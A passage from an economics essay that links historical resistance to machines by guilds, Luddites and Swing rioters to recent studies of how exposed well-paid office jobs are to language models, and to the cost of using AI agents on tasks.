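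London's silk weavers had no such ban and used force. In 1675 they spent four days breaking and burning looms that, they complained, let one man do the work of nearly twenty. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* calls this the first major recorded act of machine breaking in England.

Banning a machine does little to protect local producers if foreigners can still import the goods it makes. Most European governments therefore also blocked imports of ribbons woven on the loom in the Netherlands and Basel, Ogilvie reports. Basel's weavers had copied a Dutch loom by about 1670, and cottage weavers used it in the surrounding countryside. The Historisches Museum Basel credits the loom with giving them an edge over their French competitors. The bans thus influenced where people made ribbons and how soon they used the machine.

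Edicts are better evidence of the law than of what people did. The emperor renewed his ban in 1719, probably because some people were disobeying it. Ogilvie argues that guild rules mattered even when people broke them, because illegal producers risked prosecution and had higher costs.

### Did guilds also spread skills?

The historian S. R. Epstein thought guilds did more to spread new techniques than to block them. *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, a reply by Ogilvie, sets out the four reasons he gave in 1998. Guilds let inventors profit from a monopoly, brought craftsmen together in one place, made sure masters trained apprentices, and sent journeymen from town to town with what they had learned. By Ogilvie's account, Epstein later dropped the first two reasons and relied on training and travel.

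These benefits are plausible in trades where people learned by practice and wrote little down, but Ogilvie argues that none of these benefits required a guild. In Amsterdam, parents could sign a private contract with a master and take him to court if he broke it. Around 1800, about 90% of people in the West Riding's woollen and worsted industries had never served a formal apprenticeship, yet the region's cloth industry was among the most successful in Europe. Dutch guilds did not make journeymen travel, but Dutch workers still moved around a great deal.

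Epstein also defended some of the bans, arguing that a new technique might damage high-quality cloth and that a guild had to protect its reputation. Ogilvie calls this absurd, because merchants would refuse bad cloth. That objection is too strong, since a buyer may not discover for months that a cloth wears badly. But Epstein's defence does not apply to the ribbon loom, because for decades governments had to stop people buying its ribbons, and customers who had been cheated would not have kept buying them.

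Ogilvie and Epstein are partly describing different inventions. Ogilvie accepts that guild masters adopted many new techniques and invented some themselves, when these did not threaten established members. Epstein's supporters say that guilds opposed only inventions that saved labour and welcomed those that needed more skill. But in the German state of Württemberg, Ogilvie found that weavers' guilds spent much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries opposing new kinds of worsted that took considerable skill to make. Masters seem to have judged an invention by how it would affect their incomes.

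Ogilvie's comparison of places also supports her view. By 1782, 85% of cotton manufacturing in Normandy took place in small areas outside guild control. In England, manufacturers introduced the new machines in towns without guilds, such as Manchester and Leeds, rather than in the old chartered towns that had them. This is suggestive, but low wages and plentiful mechanics may explain some of the pattern, since Kelly and colleagues link both to the growth of the textile industry.

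### Competition between towns

If guilds could block machines for centuries, why did they stop succeeding in the eighteenth century and not earlier? The economists Desmet and Parente pose this question, and in later work with Avner Greif they answer that towns had begun to compete more closely. The reasoning depends on how much work is left after a machine arrives:

work after = work before × (sales after ÷ sales before) × (labour per piece after ÷ labour per piece before)

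Suppose a loom cuts the labour needed to make a ribbon by three quarters. If a guild sells only in its own town and cheaper ribbons double its sales, its members have half as much work as before and should oppose the loom. If they can also win customers from neighbouring towns, sales might grow sixfold, which would give them 50% more work than before. A guild that refuses the loom while its neighbour accepts it may lose most of its customers. Every guild therefore has a reason to accept the loom, although they cannot all take each other's customers and may all end up with less work.

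Desmet, Greif and Parente use this argument to explain why England industrialized long before China, where they say towns competed less. It also explains why ribbon makers wanted an Empire-wide ban, since a ban in one town would have shifted the trade to another.

Competition between towns does not always defeat a guild, however. Ogilvie points out that Württemberg's worsted guilds survived for centuries alongside more inventive English and Dutch rivals because trade barriers, transport costs and political coercion protected their markets. A ruler who profited from a guild could shield it from competition. Guilds lost their power where rulers stopped protecting them, gradually in England and the Netherlands and abruptly in France, which abolished its guilds in 1791. Austria and many German states kept theirs until the 1860s or later.

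### Old laws and new petitions in Britain

Only a quarter of the guilds that existed in England in 1500 survived to 1600. English craftsmen had national laws instead. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 required a seven-year apprenticeship in many trades and let magistrates set wages. Other sixteenth-century Acts restricted who could weave woollen cloth and banned gig mills, the machines that raised the nap. If magistrates had enforced these laws strictly, manufacturers could not have staffed a mill with untrained workers, and croppers might have kept gig mills out.

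Enforcement depended on someone going to court. In 1795 opponents of the gig mill prosecuted Samuel Cook for putting up an experimental one near Marlborough in Wiltshire, and lost. In April 1802, when two manufacturers in nearby Warminster installed gig mills, the shearmen, as croppers were known there, went on strike. They sent threatening letters and burned mills and farm buildings. They also tried to prove in court that gig mills and shearing frames were a public nuisance, but this also failed.

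Manufacturers responded by asking Parliament to repeal the old laws. Parliament suspended the woollen statutes in 1803 and renewed the suspension each year until it repealed them in 1809. A society of 3,000 Gloucestershire weavers had campaigned instead to extend the apprenticeship rules to workshops with many looms. Parliament repealed the wage-setting parts of the Statute of Artificers in 1813 and the apprenticeship rules in 1814.

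Cotton handloom weavers wanted a legal minimum wage. Griffin mentions a weavers' petition said to carry more than 130,000 signatures, at a time when Britain had around 184,000 cotton handloom weavers. A minimum wage bill failed in 1808. When weavers protested in Manchester, soldiers shot two of them dead and arrested thirty. A strike then won a 20% rise, but employers cut wages again when trade slackened in late 1810.

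Parliament did allow legally fixed wages elsewhere. In Spitalfields, London's silk-weaving district, magistrates had set piece rates under special Acts since 1773. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, notes that many employers there wanted to keep these Acts because they gave the district "quietude and repose".

A minimum wage would probably have helped cotton weavers less than they hoped. According to Allen's figures, the early power loom was profitable only while hand weavers earned high wages, so a law that kept wages up would have given manufacturers a stronger reason to buy power looms. It would also have left people entering the overcrowded trade without work.

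### The Luddites

The largest wave of machine breaking began in 1811, two years after Parliament repealed the woollen statutes. The machine breakers claimed to follow a General Ludd, whose name probably came from a Ned Lud said to have smashed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. Their trades differed by region, as the table shows.

| Region | Main trade | Machines attacked | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
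| Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire, Leicestershire, from 1811 | Framework knitters, who made stockings | Stocking frames, especially new wide ones | Higher piece rates, payment in cash, apprenticed workers, no cheap "cut-up" stockings |
| West Riding of Yorkshire, 1812 | Croppers | Shearing frames and gig mills | Removal of the machines |
| Lancashire and Cheshire, 1812 | Handloom weavers, with miners and others | Power looms | Various, including cheaper food and political reform |

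The knitters began cautiously in February 1811 at Arnold, near Nottingham, by removing a small part called a jack-wire from each frame. They left the wires in local churches, to be returned if employers met their conditions. When employers refused, a crowd smashed about 60 frames on 11 March. Later that month a public meeting agreed to restore the old piece rates, which calmed most of the knitters for a while. Trade then worsened, and in November armed men broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell. They left his standard frames alone but destroyed all his wide ones, which had let him replace men with lower-paid women.

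Croppers began breaking frames around Huddersfield in February 1812. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* describes early raids by four to ten men on houses and small workshops. By early April, croppers or worried owners had put most frames out of action, except in the largest mills. About 300 men then wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury, near Wakefield.

Two nights later, between 130 and 150 men attacked Rawfolds Mill, which William Cartwright had built to finish cloth with water-powered machinery. Cartwright had been sleeping there for six weeks and had strengthened the doors. Five soldiers and four of his workers were with him. The defenders fired about 140 shots in twenty minutes. The attackers failed to get inside, and two of them died of their wounds. On 28 April four men shot William Horsfall, another mill owner, on his way home from market, and he died two days later.

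Early in 1812, while knitters were still breaking frames, Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which raised the maximum punishment for the offence from fourteen years' transportation (exile to a penal colony) to death. The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to fight in Portugal and Spain in 1808. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged three men for Horsfall's murder. Just over a week later they hanged fourteen more, including some who had attacked Rawfolds. Scattered attacks continued until 1816. Guilds had kept some machines out for generations, as an article on VoxEU points out, but the Luddite campaign ended after six years.

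### Bargaining or opposition to the machines?

Hobsbawm separates attacks on new machines from a much older practice that he calls "collective bargaining by riot". He wanted to correct the idea that machine breakers were desperate men who did not understand progress. Coalminers in north-east England, for example, burned machinery at the pithead in the 1740s and won a large wage rise. They did not object to the machinery, which made their work possible. The threat of damage alone could also protect wages. In 1829 a colliery manager told a parliamentary committee that he did not think owners could cut wages without risking the destruction of the mines.

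Sabotage also gave workers a way to put pressure on employers when they had no strike fund and lived scattered over many villages. In 1814 Nottingham's town clerk explained that a strike could hurt the firm of J. and George Ray because its knitters mostly owned their frames, so the frames stopped when the knitters did. Most firms controlled their workers by renting frames to them, and the surest way to put pressure on these firms was to break the frames. This also prevented anyone else from taking a striker's place.

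Hobsbawm's account fits the Nottinghamshire knitters well, because a better piece rate stopped their attacks for a time and the stocking frame was already about two hundred years old. It fits the croppers badly, because the shearing frame threatened to end their trade whatever their pay, and Hobsbawm himself treats their attacks as opposition to machinery. Even crowds that opposed machinery could be selective. In 1778–80 Lancashire crowds spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles, which a family could use at home, and destroyed the larger ones that suited only factories.

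History Today describes the Luddites as defending a relatively privileged position at other people's expense, much as guilds had done. That fits the croppers, but hardly Lancashire's handloom weavers, whose pay had been falling since 1806. The historian E. P. Thompson called Luddism the "crisis point" in the abolition of laws that had shielded workers from the market. His account helps to explain the timing, especially for the croppers, who had spent years trying to use the old statutes. Navickas, in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural ‘Task–scapes’ in 1812*, rejects any single explanation because demands and grievances differed so much between districts.

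### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In August 1830 men in the Elham Valley in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which took away farm labourers' main winter work. Magistrates sentenced the first offenders to only four days in jail, which encouraged labourers elsewhere. Within months the unrest spread across southern and eastern England. Rioters signed threatening letters "Swing", burned barns and ricks, and demanded higher wages and better poor relief.

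Some historians had blamed the riots on other causes, such as the loss of common land, so Caprettini and Voth tested whether parishes with more threshing machines had more riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines listed in official farming surveys, and compared the machine counts with riots across 9,674 parishes in 1830–32. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of parishes without one. After allowing for population, occupations and distance from Elham, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

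Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth used soil as an instrument to get around this. Early threshing machines paid only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavier soil therefore had fewer machines, for a reason that should have had nothing to do with how rebellious the labourers were. The estimate comes from dividing one difference by another:

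effect of one recorded machine = (difference in riots between all-clay and no-clay parishes) ÷ (difference in recorded machines) = −0.218 ÷ −0.034 ≈ 6.4

The estimate of six extra riots per machine seems implausibly high largely because it counts only machines recorded in newspaper advertisements. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement for one. If newspapers missed machines at the same rate everywhere, about nine were in use for each one recorded, and each machine accounted for roughly 0.7 extra riots, which is still a large effect.

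The estimate also assumes that soil affected riots only through threshing machines. In support, Caprettini and Voth found no effect of heavy soil on unrest before 1830. This is weak support, because they found fewer than 700 incidents from the previous seventy years, too few to reveal a modest difference. Wheat districts might also have been more prone to riot in a bad year for other reasons, such as greater dependence on seasonal work.

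Machines led to fewer riots where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land, leaving labourers with nowhere to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as tentative because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups.

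### What resistance achieved

The table shows how long each campaign seems to have delayed a machine. The dates are approximate, and something else may have contributed to each delay.

| Place and machine | Form of resistance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Saxony, ribbon loom | Imperial ban, 1685 | Up to 80 years |
| Somerset, spinning jenny | Riots, 1776 and 1781 | About 10 years |
| Wiltshire, gig mill and shearing frame | Strike and arson, 1802 | Several years, perhaps until 1815 |
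| Yorkshire, shearing frame | Luddite attacks, 1812 | A few years at most |
| Lancashire, power loom | Riots, 1826 | None visible |
| Southern and eastern England, threshing machine | Swing riots, 1830 | About 10 years |

The Lancashire riots of 1826 destroyed around 1,000 power looms, but the number in Britain still roughly quadrupled during the 1820s. Wiltshire's shearmen had more success in keeping machines out, at least for a time. Petitioners in 1816 recalled that Trowbridge had had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war with France, but complained that their number was now "Increasing Every Day".

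A district that delayed adopting machines could also lose its industry to cheaper cloth from elsewhere. Hobsbawm cites a belief that fear of the weavers kept machines out of Norwich. By 1816, according to Griffin, competition from mechanized Yorkshire had put most of the old East Anglian cloth industry out of work.

Courts sent 644 Swing rioters to prison, transported 505 and had 19 hanged. Employers soon took back the wage increases. But Griffin finds that in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s. A working paper by Caprettini and Voth reports that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas, but their published article omits this claim.

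Farm labourers were more successful than croppers, despite being poorer and less organized, partly because many farmers did not much want the machines. Labour had been cheap since the war ended, and farmers also paid the local tax that supported the unemployed. For example, a farmer who replaced four men on 8s a week with a machine that cost 26s a week to run would save 32s in wages and gain 6s. But if each man then needed 3s a week in poor relief, and the farmer paid half of the parish's poor tax, he would lose that 6s. The radical journalist William Cobbett wrote after the riots that threshing machines were "by no means a profitable concern".

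Some farmers were openly glad to be rid of threshing machines. In 1822 a farmer named Goose bribed men to break one at Ditchingham in Norfolk, probably because small farmers like him were losing out to large farmers who could afford them. In 1830 the magistrates' clerk at Hindon in Wiltshire reported that farmers were leaving their machines out for the crowd to destroy. So many magistrates advised farmers to give up the machines that the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, had to remind them that the law protected machines like any other property.

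Farms were also harder to defend than mills. Cartwright and nine other men held Rawfolds against more than 130 attackers, but no farmer could post guards on every barn and rick. Sometimes a rumour was enough to make farmers dismantle their own threshing machines. Navickas quotes the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, who wrote in April 1812 that many of his neighbours had done this for fear of the Luddites. He thought it unwise, because labourers who saw their employers' fear might decide to attack machines when they had never meant to.

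Farmers also faced less competitive pressure than cloth merchants. Threshing was only one of the costs of growing wheat, so a farmer who went back to hand threshing could still sell his crop at the market price. A merchant who kept paying croppers had to compete with mills that finished the same cloth with far less labour. The croppers' high pay added to this pressure by increasing what their employers could save with a machine.

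Hobsbawm doubts that anyone can separate what the labourers achieved from what reluctant farmers would have done anyway. With wages so low, some farmers might have gone back to hand threshing even if no one had rioted. But threshing machines spread in East Anglia in the years before 1822 even though labour was already cheap, so low wages alone are unlikely to explain why so few farmers used them in the 1830s.

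## How exposed high-wage work is to language models

Croppers and masons both earned good money in 1810, but machines took over cropping within about fifteen years, while masons kept working by hand. To find out which well-paid workers are in the croppers' position today, economists estimate how much of each job a large language model could do. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text and computer code in response to written instructions. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that a model could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone currently uses a model for those tasks.

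Exposure rises with pay by most measures, though how steeply it rises varies by measure. The exposed high-wage jobs are mostly office jobs that require a degree.

### How an exposure score is made

Most exposure scores follow a method from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study that appeared in *Science* in 2024. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that divides about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks, such as cashing cheques for casino customers. For each task, raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, half if it would need extra software built around it, and zero otherwise. If all tasks have equal weight,

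exposure = (tasks that count fully + ½ × tasks that count half) ÷ all tasks

Suppose a job has 20 tasks, of which 8 count fully and 6 count half because they need extra software. Its exposure is (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 0.55. The score would be 0.40 if those 6 tasks didn't count and 0.70 if they counted fully. Eloundou and colleagues calculate all three versions and mostly use the middle one.

A score of 0.55 does not mean that AI could do 55% of the work. If the 20 tasks take equal time and the model exactly halves the time for 8 of them, the worker saves 20% of the week. With the extra software, the saving rises to 35%. The saving could be larger, because halving the time is the minimum for a task to count.

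### Two forecasts that disagreed about pay

Ten years earlier, many economists thought that computers mainly threatened routine jobs in the middle of the pay range. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University disagreed in *The Future of Employment* (2013), the best-known forecast of the time. Experts judged whether computers could take over a sample of occupations they felt confident about, and a statistical model extended their judgements to the rest. Frey and Osborne concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk, and that the risk was greatest where pay and education were low. They expected computers to continue to have difficulty with original ideas, persuading and caring for people, and irregular manual work.

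Eloundou and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern for language models. The table gives their human raters' scores for jobs grouped by how much preparation they require.

| Preparation needed | Median income | Model alone | Half credit for extra software | Full credit for extra software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | $30,230 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 3 to 12 months | $38,215 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
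| 1 to 2 years | $54,815 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 2 to 4 years | $77,345 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Over 4 years | $81,980 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Exposure levels off among the highest-paid jobs, which include lawyers and pharmacists. It is very low in the modern equivalents of the old crafts. Occupations learned through an apprenticeship had a median income of about $56,000 but an exposure score of 0.04. Jobs that required no on-the-job training paid about $77,000 and scored 0.42.

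The two forecasts differ mainly because they concern different technology. Frey and Osborne considered the machine learning and mobile robots of the early 2010s. Language models came later and are good at writing, which Frey and Osborne had thought relatively safe from automation. In the 2023 scores, exposure was higher in jobs that need writing or programming and lower in jobs with much repetitive manual work.

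Both forecasts are now old. The raters in 2023 judged models of the GPT-3.5 generation and software they expected other people to build.

### New ratings of the same tasks

Economists still use the 2023 scores, but Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rated the tasks again for a more recent AI system. They assumed a system that could browse the web, make plans and use ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts. Seven freely available language models did the rating. Each received recent news and research about the task and some facts about the workplace, and had to divide the task into steps and base its answer on the steps that took up most of the time.

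The new ratings come in two versions. One is a simple average of the seven models' scores. The other weights the models so that their scores fit what people have used Claude for. The table compares both with the 2023 scores that GPT-4 produced.

| | 2023 scores | New scores | New scores, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average exposure, lowest-paid fifth of workers | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
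| Average exposure, highest-paid fifth of workers | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| US workers in jobs above 0.5, no credit for extra software | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| The same, half credit | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| The same, full credit | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

In all three sets of scores, the best-paid workers are far more exposed than the worst-paid. The simple average is probably the better of the new versions. About 92% of tasks show no recorded Claude use, so the fitting procedure favours the model with the lowest ratings and gives it half of the total weight.

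The number of exposed workers is much less certain than the pay pattern because it depends heavily on the weight given to tasks requiring software that doesn't exist yet. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle what that weight should be. In 2023, GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in the group that needed extra software or the ability to interpret images, while the new raters put only 12% to 24% there.

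The scores of individual jobs also changed a lot. In the fitted version, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, because much of their work happens in person or in real time. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. A forecast for one occupation can therefore depend heavily on the method, even though the overall ranking of occupations changes little.

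### What people use the models for

Ratings are opinions about what a model could do. Two AI companies have scored each occupation using records of what people ask their models to do.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls its version observed exposure. A task counts only if it appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic, and it counts for more when Claude does it with little human involvement. According to the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude use covered only 33% of it when Anthropic published the measure in early 2026. Computer programmers had the highest score, 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks, mechanics and lifeguards, scored zero. The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than those who scored zero.

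That pay gap does not independently confirm the ratings. Mouchel and colleagues note that a task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as unexposed cannot score above zero on Anthropic's measure, however often people use Claude for it. Claude is also unusually popular with programmers, who are well paid.

Later reports suggest a slight shift toward lower-paid kinds of work. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) valued each task on its chat service at the average US wage of the people who do that kind of work. The average fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90, still above the national average of $37.30 cited by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Most of the fall came from simple questions about things like sport and the weather, and from programmers moving to other Anthropic products, so it is weak evidence that low-paid workers have begun using Claude in their jobs.

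Microsoft's researchers found a much weaker link with pay. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 American conversations with the company's free Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. They matched each conversation to general work activities, such as answering customers' questions, that many occupations share. An activity adds to an occupation's score if it makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and the amount it adds is

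importance to the job × share of conversations that complete the task × share that cover a good part of the activity

Suppose an activity makes up half of a job, Copilot completes the task in 80% of conversations, and half of the conversations cover a good part of the activity. The activity then adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2, to the job's score.

The correlation between these scores and wages was only 0.13, so pay accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found a stronger link partly because they counted small occupations as heavily as large ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mouchel and colleagues compared equal fifths of the workforce and still found that exposure rose steeply with pay, even using the 2023 scores.

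A more likely reason is that Microsoft's method overstates the exposure of some low-paid service jobs. Baggage porters, bellhops and concierges score 0.30, slightly above computer occupations at 0.29 and well above lawyers and judges at 0.17. Porters and concierges do spend time giving people information, which Copilot does well, but they give it in person, often while doing physical work. The method can also miss exposed office work. Legal support workers score only 0.06, about the same as farm workers, although the group includes paralegals, whom Mouchel and colleagues rate at 0.86. The true link between exposure and pay is therefore probably stronger than 0.13, though Microsoft's study does show that many low-paid clerks and sales staff are exposed too.

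Another weakness of recorded use is that it includes failed attempts. In its January 2026 index, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, and that accounting for success rates changed which jobs appeared exposed.

### Testing models on professional work

A more direct approach is to have experts judge a model's work on professional tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI did this for 44 occupations in *GDPval* (2025). They chose the largely digital occupations with the largest wage bills in each of the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and the tasks took an expert an average of seven hours each. Other professionals compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

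The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. But the instructions were unusually complete, and the models did worse when the researchers removed some of the context. The models also could not ask questions, and finding out what a client wants can be a large part of a job.

Newer models do not always do better at this kind of work. In September, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's adaptation of GDPval, which uses a chess-style rating scale. By the usual chess formula, the newer model would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. It also took far fewer steps per task, which may explain its lower score.

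The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. AI agents, which are models that can carry out many steps by themselves using software tools, attempt projects that freelancers had done for pay. An agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its own model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

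Neither test can show whether exposure rises with pay. GDPval covers occupations with large total wage bills, which can result from high pay or from many workers. The Remote Labor Index covers only work that freelancers can do remotely. But the results make the ratings for office work more believable. In 2023, the high scores for well-paid office jobs depended largely on software that nobody had built. Two years later, a model matched or beat an expert in nearly half of GDPval's comparisons.

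If the 2023 scores are out of date because the extra software the raters imagined has arrived, they understate the exposure of high-wage work the most. With all of that software available, the score for jobs needing two to four years' preparation would rise from 0.47 to 0.71, while the score for jobs needing less than three months would rise only from 0.06 to 0.09.

### Problems with the scores

The raters in 2023 often disagreed about individual tasks. When asked whether a model alone would be enough, GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same answer 81% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance because each said yes to only about 15% of tasks. The published figures imply that GPT-4 said yes to only about a third of the tasks that the human raters said yes to.

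One problem was that the human raters knew a lot about language models but little about the jobs. They mostly rated general activities without seeing which occupations these belonged to. For example, a casino cashier and an online merchant both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but only the merchant does it entirely on a computer.

Many of these errors cancel out in the average for a whole occupation. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 across occupations between one set of language-model scores and another measure of AI exposure. This suggests that the broad ranking is more reliable than the label on any one task, though it doesn't prove that either measure is right.

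Adding up separate tasks can also mislead, because tasks depend on each other. Early typesetting machines could pick out letters quickly but saved little, since a person still had to space every line. Anthropic cites a 2025 paper by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who describe jobs in which one badly done task spoils the whole product. Employment in such jobs might not change until AI can help with every task. Two jobs that both score 0.55 could have quite different prospects, depending on how much the tasks AI can help with rely on those it can't.

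For a worker, the most important limitation of an exposure score is that it does not distinguish help from replacement. A model that halves the time a lawyer needs for a contract might let the lawyer serve more clients or let the firm employ fewer lawyers, and the score is the same either way. Tomlinson and colleagues try to separate the two by recording both what the user wants to achieve and what Copilot does. If someone asks how to mend a boiler, the user is doing repair work and Copilot is explaining. In 40% of conversations, the user's activities and Copilot's did not overlap at all. By this measure, AI is more likely to assist people in physical jobs, such as preparing food, and to take over tasks in media and finance. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against reading this as a forecast of which jobs will disappear.

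Whether AI helps with a job or takes it over also depends on the product people use. In its June index, Anthropic (2026) compared ordinary conversations with sessions in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude work by itself for long stretches. People asked for much the same blog posts and articles in both, but the typical conversation took 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical Claude Code session contained a single instruction. A writer might work with the model in a conversation but hand over the whole job in Claude Code, so a fixed score for "writing articles" can't capture the difference.

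For now, people stay more involved when the work is well paid. In work conversations with Claude, users took 1.53 times as many turns on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on tasks from the worst-paid third. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude is helping people do such work more than replacing them. But longer tasks naturally need more discussion, and the figures leave out Claude Code, where people delegate most.

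### Do exposed tasks resemble the early mechanized crafts?

Repetition was the best guide to which hand trades employers mechanized, but it is a much poorer guide to exposure now. Allowing for other features of a job, the 2023 exposure scores rise with repetitive mental work but fall with repetitive manual work. The more exposed jobs also have very different working conditions from cropping and block printing. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* compares 754 occupations and finds that the more exposed ones score lower for dullness, dirt and danger, even within the same broad family of jobs.

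Variety in their work probably protects workers less than it used to, because switching a machine to a new task is now so easy. A new calico pattern meant paying for a new cylinder, but a person who wants a language model to do something different only has to write a new instruction.

The closest resemblance is in the material. Documents and computer code can be given to a model as easily as cloth could be brought to a machine, but a wall still can't be brought to either. Construction workers score 0.07 on Microsoft's measure, and today's textile and clothing workers score 0.05.

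Much of the exposed work is harder to check than cloth was. In GDPval, experts in the same occupation agreed on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time. Programs are easier to check because someone can run them, which may be one reason programmers top Anthropic's list. The consequences of a mistake also seem to matter, as they did when printers kept expensive silk away from the rollers. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing repeat prescriptions as a task that a model alone could speed up, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. The law on prescribing may be as much of an obstacle as the risk of error.

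For the June index, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and asked which of their tasks AI would never be able to do. The most common answers concerned judgement and knowledge of the particular situation. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could already do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. The experienced workers may well be right about current models, since they tend to get the cases that don't fit a written instruction. Their view is weaker evidence about later models. Woolcombers also had judgement that early machines lacked, but Heilmann's machine made it unnecessary.

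## Whether high wages speed the use of AI in a job

Even when a language model can do a task, an employer may not use it, because someone has to pay for the model, check its work and redo whatever it gets wrong. High wages raise both the value of the hours saved and the cost of the checking.

### What AI saves on one task

Suppose a task takes two hours and the worker costs the employer w dollars an hour. An AI agent attempts the task for a charge of c. The worker then spends 0.4 hours checking the result. The agent succeeds 70% of the time, and the worker redoes the other 30% by hand, which adds an average of 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 hours. So

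cost by hand = 2w

cost with AI = c + 0.4w + 0.6w = c + w

saving = w − c

If the agent costs $40 for a task that takes a worker an hour, the employer saves $50 a task when the worker costs $90 an hour and loses $10 when the worker costs $30. So far this works like the break-even rule for hand trades, with a break-even wage of $40 an hour.

Slow checking changes the result completely. If the check takes 1.4 hours, the cost with AI is c + 2w, which is more than the cost by hand at any wage. For a task of h hours, a success rate of p and a check of k hours,

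saving = (p × h − k) × w − c

The part in brackets is the number of working hours saved. A high wage favours AI only if that number is positive.

Success rates differ widely even within one company. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026). They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models. On a two-hour task, AI with a 79% success rate saves time only if checking its work takes less than about 95 minutes, and at 25% the limit falls to half an hour.

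When AI is very cheap, wages have little influence on whether an employer uses it. If the charge in the first example fell from $40 to $4, the break-even wage would also fall to $4, and the employer would gain from using AI for almost any worker in a rich country. The gain would still be larger for better-paid workers.

The example also assumes the check catches every mistake. If 2% of tasks went out with an error that cost $1,000 to fix, the average cost would rise by $20 a task. Early combing machines lost money in the same way, by spoiling wool.

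### A machine that no single trade has to pay for

Horrocks could recover the cost of developing his loom only from weaving, so weavers' pay and the size of the trade determined whether it was worth perfecting. A large language model can draft contracts, answer customers and write code, and its developer can recover the cost of training it from all of these uses together, so no single occupation's wages have to justify that cost. AI may therefore be used even in a trade too small or too poorly paid to justify developing a machine just for it.

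Wages still affect which jobs people use the model for. It often needs extra software, access to the employer's records and testing on real cases before it is very useful in a particular job. Developers and employers have the strongest reason to pay for these where wages are high.

Earlier AI was more like the loom, because each job needed its own system. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) estimated the cost of computer vision, which recognizes things in images. It concluded that only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks AI could do went to tasks worth automating at the time. In one example, a bakery's five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could save the bakery at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and run.

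The cost of such a system depended on the details of the job. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) measures these details for more than 420 tasks by counting the judgements each task involves and the possible answers to each judgement. A system that helps zoologists identify animals makes only one judgement but may have to choose among 500 species, while another task might need 20 yes-or-no judgements. These figures are rough because the initial estimates came from ChatGPT. General models can now interpret many kinds of image without separate training, so the 23% is mainly of historical interest.

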